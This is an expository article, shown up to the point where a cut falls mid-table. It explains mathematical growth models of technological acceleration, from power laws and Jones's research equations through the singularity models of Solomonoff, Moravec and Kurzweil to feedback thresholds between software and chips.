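# Mathematical models of accelerating technological progress and feedback between fields

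## How a claim of accelerating progress becomes an equation

Mathematical models of accelerating technological progress are equations that relate how fast a technology improves to how far it has already advanced. Economists developed many of them to explain why incomes have grown, and since the 1980s computer scientists have written others to work out what would happen if machines took over improving machines. Both groups of models rest on the idea that technology speeds up its own improvement because better tools help people make better tools. When this one idea is written as an equation, it covers progress that slows down, progress at a steady percentage a year, and progress that, on paper, becomes infinite on a date one can calculate.

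The best-known version in words comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument relies on repetition: the first machine builds a second, which is better at design and so builds a better third. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, quote Good's earlier version, from 1959, in which a machine costing perhaps $100 million works on its own successor.

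The argument gives good reason to think a loop exists, but Good's premises don't specify how large each improvement is compared with the one before. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third 5 percent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 percent better than the third, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but the total improvement never reaches 22 percent. Whether there is an explosion depends on the relative size of successive improvements, and the purpose of writing an equation is to make that quantity explicit.

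### What the equation has to specify

The simplest equation for such a loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of the technology and dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. If p is 0, the level doesn't affect the speed. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if p is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

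Economists would call p an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. Here the output is the speed of improvement and the input is A. Elasticities can vary, but a power law like this one makes the strong assumption that p is the same for a crude early technology as for a very advanced one.

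The choice of what A measures can also change p. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and people who agree on which of two systems is better may still disagree about how much better it is. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On that measure the same programs have improved exponentially, so p is 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the more basic one.

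Some changes of scale do less harm. If B = A^m, with m positive, then B obeys an equation of the same form with exponent 1 + (p − 1)/m, which lies on the same side of 1 as p did. If a quantity goes to infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too, but a measure with a ceiling does not. Ord compares a system's mean time between failures with its percentage of correct answers. On the day the system stops making mistakes, the first measure becomes infinite and the second reaches 100 percent, although nothing impossible has happened.

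Much recent work avoids measuring intelligence by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of AI performance. One simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use is the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By this measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency is much easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a narrower concept.

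In dA/dt = kA^p, the only driver of A is A itself, and everything else (researchers, money, laboratories) is part of the constant k. In practice, these inputs rarely stay fixed. If a government triples the research budget, progress may speed up without any feedback. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reserve the term self-sustaining acceleration for a growth rate that rises even though no outside input, such as human labour or computing power, grows. Here and throughout, the growth rate is the change in a quantity per unit of time divided by its current level.

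### Solving it

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). It falls as A climbs if p is below 1, stays constant if p is exactly 1, and rises if p is above 1. To get the whole path, put the A terms on one side, A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate from a starting level A0. For every p except 1 the result is

A(t) = [A0^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

When p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A follows a power of time. A grows linearly for p = 0, as the square of time for p = 1/2, and as the tenth power for p = 0.9. A tenth power grows fast for a long time, but exponential growth at any rate eventually overtakes it.

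When p equals 1, the formula breaks down (it would divide by zero) and the solution is ordinary exponential growth, A(t) = A0 e^(kt).

When p is above 1, the term (1 − p)kt is negative, so the bracket shrinks, and it reaches zero at

t* = A0^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

The outer exponent is also negative, so A is one over a positive power of something that goes to zero at t*, and A goes to infinity there. This is hyperbolic growth, and mathematicians call the finite date a singularity. The word has gained many other meanings in writing about the future, but below it means only a finite date at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity.

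If p = 2, k = 0.1 and A0 = 1, then t* = 1/(0.1 × 1) = 10 and the path simplifies to A(t) = 10/(10 − t). The table compares this path with those for two other exponents, using the same k and A0, so all three initially grow at 10 percent per unit of time.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
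| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 50 | 12.25 | 148 | no value |

The date is finite because the doubling times add up to a finite total. With p = 2, the first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 units. For a general p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The total is finite only when that factor is below 1, which means p is greater than 1.

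Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if p is above 1, but it can be hard to tell from data whether it is. With p = 1.1, and k and A0 as before, the singularity moves out to t = 100. At t = 10, this path has reached 2.87, and the pure exponential, which never reaches infinity, has reached 2.72. Noisy data could easily hide this gap of about 5 percent.

Few people who use these models expect A to become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. He treats the singularity as a feature of the model, which must stop matching reality at some earlier point, for instance because A has a ceiling. The model can still be useful before then, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of an epidemic or a bacterial colony well even though both run out of room. A hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of A, because so much of the increase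 happens shortly before t*.

Growth can also overtake every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. In double-exponential growth, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, and so does the growth rate. In the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, for example, the logarithm doubles at each step, but every term is finite. Double-exponential and hyperbolic growth both count as super-exponential because their growth rates rise without limit, so they eventually overtake every exponential. No choice of p in dA/dt = kA^p gives double-exponential growth, so anyone who starts from this power law rules it out, perhaps without noticing.

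### Putting researchers into the equation

So far nobody has done any research. The standard way to include researchers comes from the economist Charles Jones. Several growth models of the time implied that a country with more researchers should grow at a permanently faster rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. In the notation used here its central equation is

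dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ (delta) is a constant that measures how productive that labour is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time may find the same result or get in each other's way, so doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice the progress. There is no such loss when λ = 1, but when λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers multiplies progress by only about 1.41.

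The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further progress becomes as the field advances. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). Each time A doubles, the growth rate for a given research force falls by a factor of 2^β, so it halves when β = 1.

β combines two opposing effects of past discoveries. They help later researchers, but they also use up the easy finds. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) compares research to fishing in a pond with only a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help enough that a researcher adds more to A in absolute terms than a predecessor did, though a smaller percentage. If β is above 1, even the absolute contribution shrinks. The common claim that ideas are getting harder to find can refer to either case, and the equation distinguishes them by the value of β.

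Microchips show why a model should include research labour. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, or roughly 35 percent growth a year. That growth is nearly a perfect exponential, so someone fitting dA/dt = kA^p to it would report p = 1. But Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports that doubling chip density took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as in the early 1970s. Growth stayed steady because companies kept hiring more people. Jones's equation with β above 0 implies that growth would have slowed if they had kept research effort constant.

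If the number of researchers, L, is constant, Jones's equation reduces to the one-field equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 − β, which is below 1 for any positive β. A then rises without limit, as a power of time, but its growth rate keeps falling. Sustained exponential growth requires something else in the equation to grow exponentially. In Jones's account, that is the number of researchers, which follows population in the long run. Jones considers population the least objectionable place to assume exactly exponential growth, because people reproduce in proportion to their number.

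Suppose, then, that L grows at a constant rate n. For A also to grow at a constant rate g, the gain from extra researchers has to cancel the rising difficulty exactly, so λn = βg, and therefore

g = (λ/β)n

A path like this, on which every quantity grows at its own constant rate, is called balanced growth. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research (r), is the long-run percentage gain in a technology from one percent more research effort. If λ = 0.8 and β = 1.6, for example, r is 0.5, so research effort that grows at 4 percent a year keeps the technology growing at 2 percent a year.

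The formula also suggests how to estimate r from historical data. On a balanced path, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research that went into it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional inference that returns are high if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. Estimating r in practice is more difficult.

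### Letting the technology do its own research

In Jones's equation the researchers are people, and improving A does not directly produce more of them. Good's machines are different, because the thing under improvement also does the improving. Ord and Shah and colleagues both describe a simple way to write this down. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, assume that AI systems can do all the research, and let C be the computing power available to run them. Then the amount of research labour is

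L = CA

If a certain stock of chips runs a thousand artificial researchers today, and better algorithms halve the computing power each one needs, the same chips run two thousand. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C held fixed, this is again dA/dt = kA^p, where k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is larger than in the human case by λ because each improvement makes more researchers available. Growth is hyperbolic if p is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is greater than 1.

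Two cases with the same λ show how much the outcome depends on β. In both, λ = 0.6, so doubling the number of artificial researchers multiplies progress by 1.52. If β = 0.4 (r = 1.5, p = 1.2), each doubling of A makes proportional progress 1.32 times harder. The extra researchers more than offset this, so the growth rate rises by about 15 percent per doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the model reaches its singularity after about 7.7 years. If β = 0.9 (r = 0.67, p = 0.7), each doubling of A makes proportional progress 1.87 times harder. The extra researchers only partly offset this, so the growth rate falls by 19 percent per doubling. After ten doublings, the technology is about a thousand times better, and the next doubling takes eight times as long as the first.

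In both cases every generation of machines designs a better one, as Good described, and research is fully automated from the beginning, but only one case leads to an explosion. Good left out the premise that r exceeds 1, meaning that a given percentage improvement in the machines raises their research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism, and add that bottlenecks elsewhere in the loop could also prevent an explosion. The value of r depends on how hard a particular field is to improve, so it can't be derived from the idea of an ultraintelligent machine.

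Good may have meant something looser by "explosion". He also predicted in the 1965 passage that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, which could happen even with r below 1, since A would still keep climbing. The value of r alone also does not determine the speed of progress. Ord notes that if automation made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would fit into each year. The date of a singularity depends on k and on the gap between λ and β as well as on their ratio. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.04, r is 1.5, as in the first case above, but p is only 1.02 and the approach to the singularity is far slower.

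The derivation also makes two simplifications that, according to Shah and colleagues, bias it in opposite directions. The model is too optimistic about growth because it treats research as purely mental work, while AI researchers also have to run experiments that use a lot of computing power. But it is too cautious in keeping the stock of computing power fixed, since that stock is likely to grow. Ord's more basic reservation is that a model in which A is efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", with more and more copies of a researcher of constant ability. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but the model does not cover an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

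Two fields are coupled when the level of one appears in the equation of the other, as it would if better AI sped up chip design and better chips sped up AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that feedback between fields can offset diminishing returns within them, so the one-field condition no longer determines the outcome.

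### Notation

The literature uses the same letters for different things. Notation for the growth exponent also varies: Ord writes r and Shah and colleagues write γ. Jones often writes φ for 1 − β. The table defines the symbols used from here on, including three for models with several fields or partial automation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A, A0 | Level of a technology; its level at the start |
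| k | Constant that sets the pace of improvement |
| p | Growth exponent in dA/dt = kA^p |
| t* | Date of a singularity |
| L, C | Research labour; computing power |
| λ | Elasticity of progress to research labour; below 1 when researchers duplicate effort |
| β | Diminishing returns: how much harder progress becomes as a field advances |
| r | Returns to research, λ/β |
| φ | Spillover: elasticity of one field's rate of improvement to the level of another field |
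| f | Automation share: fraction of a sector's tasks that machines do instead of people |
| θ | Elasticity of substitution: how easily one input replaces another; below 1, the scarcer input limits output |

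## The case that computing speeds up its own improvement

A feedback loop is easiest to picture in computing, because engineers already use existing computers to design new ones. Between 1985 and 2003, three computer scientists modelled this feedback with equations. Ord describes their work as little known, and notes that some of it treated computers as the source of research labour, the assumption behind L = CA, long before recent economic models of AI did.

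### Replacing the computer scientists

In the simplest version of the argument, each doubling of computer speed takes designers two years of work, and from some date the designers are themselves programs running on the newest machines. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years, so speed would pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010). He quotes the series from a 1996 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, but traces the argument to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985).

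In the notation of the previous section, the series describes growth with p = 2, λ = 1 and β = 0. These values mean that a designer who runs twice as fast gets twice as much done, and that the thousandth doubling takes no more work than the first.

Solomonoff himself imagined more designers, where the series has faster ones. Training the first machine with human-level ability in computer science might be very expensive, but copying its memory into a second machine would cost little, so the number of artificial computer scientists would depend mainly on the price of hardware. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the amount spent each year on adding machines. Then

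dc/dt = Rx

dx/dt = acx

In the first equation, money buys artificial researchers at the current price of computing. In the second, the growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set a at 0.173 so that the human community alone would double x every four years, as he believed it was then doing. When machines add as much research capacity as the humans supply, c is 2 and x doubles every two years.

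Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives Rx = R + a(c² − 1)/2, and therefore

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

As c grows, the c² term dominates and the growth exponent is effectively 2, so c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. R = 1 means that a year's budget, at starting prices, buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated the time to infinity as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01 (an exact solution shortens each by about a tenth of a year). Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the singularity by only about 17 years. The budget stays constant in dollars, so the acceleration comes entirely from cheaper computing.

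Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then and, at the going rate of progress, about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from that point corresponds to R = 0.1, which gives about eleven more years. The calculation assumed that someone would have found a general theory of problem solving in the meantime, which he thought could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

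He claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, and did not expect it to become infinite. Even this smaller claim depends on the equations holding almost until the singularity. In the model with R = 0.1, c passes 10 about fourteen months before the singularity and 100 only six weeks before it.

In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff suggested that a machine n times as large would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than two people talking can. That would put λ above 1, whereas the duplicated effort Jones describes would put it below 1. Solomonoff supported the suggestion with an analogy to human communication but gave no measurements.

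Machines that are cheap to copy can raise growth even without this loop. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines become cheap enough to replace workers. The economy then doubles in months instead of years, although technological progress does not speed up in response. This is partly because factories can build machines to meet demand, while human workers take years to grow up.

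### How Moravec reached infinity

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started from the idea that innovations multiply one another. An algorithm that halves the work and a circuit design that doubles the number of logic gates in a given space together give a fourfold gain, and ten such innovations give about a thousandfold. If W is "world knowledge" and V is computer speed, each equal addition to W multiplies V by the same factor:

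V = e^W

It follows that dV/dt = V × dW/dt, and everything then depends on who produces the knowledge. If a fixed number of people add to it at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1 and V grows exponentially. That is Moore's law, the name for the regular doubling of components on a chip. If computers produce all the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, dW/dt = V, so dV/dt = V² and growth is hyperbolic. Moravec thought it most realistic to add the two contributions together:

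dV/dt = V + V²

The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), with the singularity at t = 0. It stays close to Moore's law until the last few years. If people working alone would double computer speed every two years, then ten years before the singularity, speed is only 3 percent above the Moore's law path. It is a third above four years before, and double two years before, which is when computers first contribute as much to knowledge as people do. Decades of steady doubling are therefore not evidence for or against the model, because the model with human researchers alone predicts the same data.

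Moravec called the assumption V = e^W "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge itself takes computation. He found that weaker assumptions still produce a singularity, even if V grows only as e raised to the square root or fourth root of W. With V = W, growth is only exponential. But if both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to W, the world's total computing power grows as W², which again produces a singularity.

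Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) reduces all this to the one-field power law, which still has a singularity for every growth exponent above 1.

This robustness is the best argument for taking the singularity seriously as a feature of the mathematics, but it has little to do with computers. Moravec scaled every constant to 1, so his equations contain no dates, and he had no data on how the growth of knowledge responds to computing power.

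### Kurzweil's double exponential

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued more broadly that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the methods produced by one stage to create the next, so its pace increases exponentially. He added another feedback loop, in which people devote more resources to a process as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

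The equations appear most clearly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. V is now the number of calculations per second that a given sum buys, and W is the knowledge relevant to designing and building computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power:

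V = c1W

dW/dt = c2V

Substituting V = c1W into dW/dt = c2V gives dW/dt = c1c2W, whose solution is W = W0 e^(c1c2t). This is the one-field equation with p = 1, so V and W, each of which speeds the other's growth, both grow exponentially. Kurzweil considered V = c1W conservative for the same reason that Moravec had used V = e^W.

A plain exponential did not match his data. When he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers, the doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and to about one year by 2001. He therefore added the resources that people deploy for computation, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially:

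N = c3 e^(c4t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to total computation, which is the money spent multiplied by what each dollar buys:

dW/dt = c2NV = c1c2c3 e^(c4t) W

The growth rate of W is c1c2c3 e^(c4t), which rises exponentially at the rate c4. Adding up the growth rate over time gives the logarithm of W, and so

W = W0 exp[(c1c2c3/c4)(e^(c4t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential. If knowledge at first grows at 10 percent a year and spending at 5 percent, the growth rate of knowledge reaches 16 percent after ten years and 122 percent after fifty. By then W has risen about 5 billion-fold, compared with 148-fold under steady growth at 10 percent.

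The 2001 essay has the same set-up, but its printed solution simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises linearly with time. Sandberg's survey repeats that form, which the 2005 appendix corrects.

In both versions, the growth rate rises only because spending, N, rises for reasons outside the equations. The feedback between V and W produces steady exponential growth, so if spending stopped growing, the growth rate would stay constant. Kurzweil's equations therefore do not describe self-sustaining acceleration, although his verbal account, in which better computing attracts more money, suggests that he had it in mind.

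### Why Kurzweil ruled out a literal singularity

Kurzweil uses "Singularity" to mean a phase of nearly vertical growth, too fast for unenhanced people to follow, in which growth rates remain finite. In the 2005 appendix, he acknowledges that dW/dt = W^a gives a true singularity whenever a is above 1. He rejects such exponents because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the trends to date fit a double exponential.

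A limit on matter and energy would eventually stop both curves, because a double exponential also passes any finite ceiling, only later. The limit therefore gives no reason to prefer one curve over the other before then. Sandberg argues that a growth model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on whether it breaks down in the future.

Kurzweil gave a different argument in an exchange with Moravec and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay had popularised the word "singularity" in this sense. Sandberg quotes Kurzweil as saying that an exponent above 1 is "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds", but that a logarithmic factor is easier to defend. His example was the internet. If the number of users doubles, the network becomes more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable. Kurzweil took the value to each user to be proportional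 to log n, which makes the total value n log n. The inventor of Ethernet, Bob Metcalfe, had put it at n². Applied to knowledge, this gives

dW/dt = W + W ln W

In his 2003 note Moravec solved the same equation and obtained W = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential in which the acceleration sustains itself but W stays finite at every date. He also found that squaring the logarithm is enough to restore the singularity, so that W becomes infinite at a finite date. Whether the model predicts a singularity therefore depends on the power of the logarithm. Kurzweil's evidence for that power is a judgement about how much people value a larger network, and he did not show that the growth of knowledge follows the same formula.

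The more serious difficulty is the assumption that spending, N, grows at a fixed rate regardless of knowledge, W. Sandberg questions this because knowledge makes the economy larger and computing more useful. If N rises with even a small positive power of W, the exponent on W exceeds 1 and the model has the finite-time singularity that Kurzweil wanted to avoid.

Economics offers a way to make this precise. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, argues that the important quantity is the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Call it ε. In Kurzweil's model a dollar buys V calculations, so the price of a calculation is 1/V and people with fixed incomes buy an amount proportional to V^ε. That amount is the total computation, NV, which drives the growth of knowledge. Since V is proportional to W, the model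 becomes

dW/dt = kW^ε

The growth exponent is the elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is above 1, cheaper computing attracts more spending and growth is hyperbolic. If ε is below 1, people spend less as computing gets cheaper, and the growth rate falls. If ε is 1, spending does not respond to price, and steady economic growth from other causes then produces Kurzweil's double exponential.

According to Quiggin, an economist, the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, which is why information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. He leaves open whether it will be above or below 1 as AI makes computation much cheaper. In these equations, a small change in buying habits would make the difference between a singularity and a slowdown. This sensitivity is a reason to distrust any confident forecast from the model, including Kurzweil's.

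### From equations to a law

Nobody estimated the constants in these models from data on research. Solomonoff set one constant to match the four-year doubling time and chose several values of R for illustration. Kurzweil left c1 to c4 without numerical values and fitted a double-exponential curve directly to computing speed per dollar.

Kurzweil's fitted curve can be used to check c4. On that curve, the growth rate of computing power rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 percent a year, and in the model spending must also grow at 1.2 percent a year. Kurzweil put spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At that growth rate, the world would already have been spending about $300 billion a year in 1905, in the age of mechanical tabulators. Spending must have grown much faster, so either each extra dollar bought far less progress than the equation assumes or progress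 became harder over time.

None of the three models lets research get harder as a field advances, but the record of chips suggests that this omission matters less than one might expect. Jones's figure of an 18-fold increase in the research needed to double chip density covers about 19 doublings, so each took roughly 16 percent more research than the one before. In the opening example of artificial designers, each doubling would then take 0.58 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.5 times, and the series would sum to about 4.8 years instead of 4. Equivalently, the returns to research r are between 4 and 5, far above the threshold of 1.

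That calculation is the strongest empirical support for the early models, but it assumes that computers can do everything the chip industry's researchers do, and do it faster as chips improve. None of the data test this assumption. Chip clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, then levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz because faster switching produced too much heat. Engineers have since put more processors on each chip to work in parallel. Adding processors lets a chip run more artificial designers at once but does not make any of them think faster, so some of the gain may be lost to duplicated effort.

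Better chips also do not automatically make better computing. Computing power in use has grown exponentially because three things grew exponentially together: the number of components on chips, the performance of whole computer systems, and the number of people and companies using computers.

Progress in chips relied on shrinking their parts. A chip consists of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, and reducing each one to 0.71 of its former length and width doubles how many fit in the same area. Few other technologies work this way. A car that travelled 1,600 miles on a gallon of fuel would be only about six doublings better than today's most efficient models, but engineers have no way to build one.

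A computer also needs memory, cooling, communication links and software that can use the extra processors. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, even unlimited parallel processors can make it at most ten times faster. Engineers partly got around this limit by splitting up the data instead of the program. This works well for tasks such as searching large collections, but only when the work can be divided this way.

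The cost of a factory for new chips doubles about every four years, so the industry needs a growing market to finance each generation. A new product spreads exponentially at first, because every user shows it to others, but slows as fewer potential users remain. Companies have kept growth going by moving to new products and technologies before the old ones saturated. Kurzweil uses a single equation for V to cover both chips and systems, and he assumes the growth of the market in N.

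Kurzweil described each technology as an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau, and argued that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. Integrated circuits were the fifth in his sequence, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. But his equations contain no S-curves and no mechanism that produces a successor on time. Solomonoff had cited much the same succession in 1985 but concluded more modestly that, for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

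The choice of equation can also reflect what its author hopes to find. Sandberg warns that people who believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to fit models that produce it. He found the opposite habit among economists. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, for instance, required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never have been zero at a finite date in the past. In the one-field equation, the first condition rules out p above 1 and the second rules out p below 1, leaving only exact exponential growth. Sandberg objects that a simple model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. He concludes from his survey that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. This is true of the equations, but he says the real issue is whether models with a strong connection to reality behave the same way.

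### How Kurzweil puts it now

Kurzweil still defends the law, with a simpler claim about the data. On a TWiT podcast, he said the computing power available for a given cost had risen 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half on average. He added that better software can multiply that gain by up to millions, depending on the task, and called Moore's law only "a piece of" the trend. Fortune reports that he expects the Singularity around 2045.

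In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his plot of computing power on a logarithmic scale curved upwards, and he introduced exponentially growing spending to explain the curve. But when he talked to Science Friday about his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he based his forecast on the price-performance of computation being "a straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line on such a graph means exponential growth at a constant rate. The first pair of his equations is enough to produce that, and it doesn't support the second level of exponential growth that made his original law distinctive. The line can't establish even the first pair, because spending on computing rose over the same decades and, as with chip density, may have kept the growth steady.

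## The case that fields which help one another can cross a threshold

Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil all in effect treated computing as a single field. But different people work on software and on chips, and the two do not get harder to improve at the same rate. Davidson and colleagues instead model research as a network of fields. Each field has its own diminishing returns, and progress in one can speed up research in others. In such a network, two fields can go to infinity together even though either one would slow down if the other stopped improving.

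### Software and chips

Let S be the level of software and H the quality of chips, measured for instance by how many calculations a chip performs per second. If the number of researchers in both fields is fixed, and the units are chosen so that all constants equal 1, a two-field model is

dS/dt = S^(1−βS) H^φS

dH/dt = H^(1−βH) S^φH

Here βS and βH measure diminishing returns in software and chips, φS is the spillover from chips to software research, and φH is the spillover in the other direction. If one field stops advancing, the other follows the one-field equation with p = 1 − β, and its growth rate falls.

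Suppose that chips improve at a steady 10 percent a year. This raises the speed of software research by φS × 10 percent a year, while software's own growth makes further proportional progress harder, by βS times that growth. The two effects cancel when software grows at φS/βS times 10 percent. In the same way, steady growth in software can sustain φH/βH times as much growth in chips. After one trip round the loop, the original growth therefore comes back multiplied by

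(φS/βS) × (φH/βH)

If this number is above 1, each trip returns more growth than the last. The condition for a singularity is therefore

φS × φH > βS × βH

This reasoning locates the threshold, but it starts from steady growth and so does not prove that anything becomes infinite beyond it. For a proof, define s = S^βS and h = H^βH. Differentiating these removes each field's own level from its equation:

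ds/dt = βS h^m, where m = φS/βH

dh/dt = βH s^n, where n = φH/βS

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that h^(m+1) equals a constant times s^(n+1), plus another constant. Once s is large, the added constant hardly matters and h is proportional to s^((n+1)/(m+1)). Putting this into the equation for s leaves

ds/dt ≈ k s^p, where p = m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

The two-field model reduces to the one-field equation, which has a singularity if p is greater than 1. That requires mn + m > m + 1, so the loop's strength, mn, must be greater than 1.

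*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) contains a proof that uses the same change of variables on a similar pair of equations. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote the proof at Jones's request. Jones and two co-authors had published a faulty proof in 2019. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, but Jones suspected that a cleaner one existed.

### An example on each side of the threshold

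Let βS = 1 and βH = 0.2. Neither software (S) nor chips (H) then grows exponentially by itself. With chips fixed, each doubling of S halves its growth rate, so S grows linearly with time. Chips have much milder diminishing returns. With software fixed, each doubling of H lowers its growth rate by 13 percent, so H grows as the fifth power of time.

The product of the two β values is 0.2. If both spillovers are 0.4, their product is 0.16, which is too small. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, which is enough. The table shows the path of S in both cases, starting from S = H = 1.

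| Time | S with spillovers of 0.4 | S with spillovers of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 170 | 3,400 |
| 20 | 6,100 | 530 billion |
| 23.5 | 18,000 | infinite |

With spillovers of 0.4, S eventually grows like t^15 and H like t^35, indefinitely. One can check this by substitution. If S is proportional to t^15, then dS/dt is proportional to t^14. The right-hand side of the software equation, S^0 × H^0.4, is also proportional to t^14, because 0.4 × 35 = 14. In the chip equation, dH/dt is proportional to t^34, and so is H^0.8 × S^0.4, because 0.8 × 35 + 0.4 × 15 = 34.

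With spillovers of 0.5, S and H both go to infinity at the same date, the singularity t*. S behaves like (t* − t)^−14 and H like (t* − t)^−30. Differentiating S gives the power −15, matching H^0.5. Differentiating H gives −31, matching H^0.8 × S^0.5, whose power is −24 − 7 = −31.

The threshold lies at spillovers of about 0.447, the square root of 0.2. If both spillovers are 0.45, just above the threshold, the singularity still comes, but at about t = 450 instead of 23.5. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that output in their full model may likewise take many decades to diverge if the feedback is only slightly above the threshold.

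The early growth rate of a single field is a poor guide to what follows, because it can change just because the two fields are still adjusting to each other. In the explosive case, software's growth rate first drops from 100 percent to about 70 percent per unit of time, and starts to rise only when S has grown more than sixfold. In the other case, the growth rate of chips first climbs from 100 to 114 percent and then keeps falling.

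Since only the products matter, strong help in one direction can make up for weak help in the other. Spillovers of 0.25 and 1 give the same loop strength as two spillovers of 0.5. The mild diminishing returns in chips also make the threshold easier for software to cross. If βH were 1, like βS, the geometric mean of the spillovers would have to exceed 1 instead of 0.447. A field that is easy to improve can thus help one that is hard to improve cross the threshold, as long as each field helps the other.

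### More than two fields

With more fields, the same reasoning needs a table. Let φij be the spillover from field j into field i, and divide it by βi, the diminishing returns of the field that receives the help. The result says how much growth in field i one unit of growth in field j can sustain. Written in rows and columns, these numbers form the feedback matrix. For software and chips with spillovers of 0.5, it is

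| | From software | From chips |
|---|---|---|
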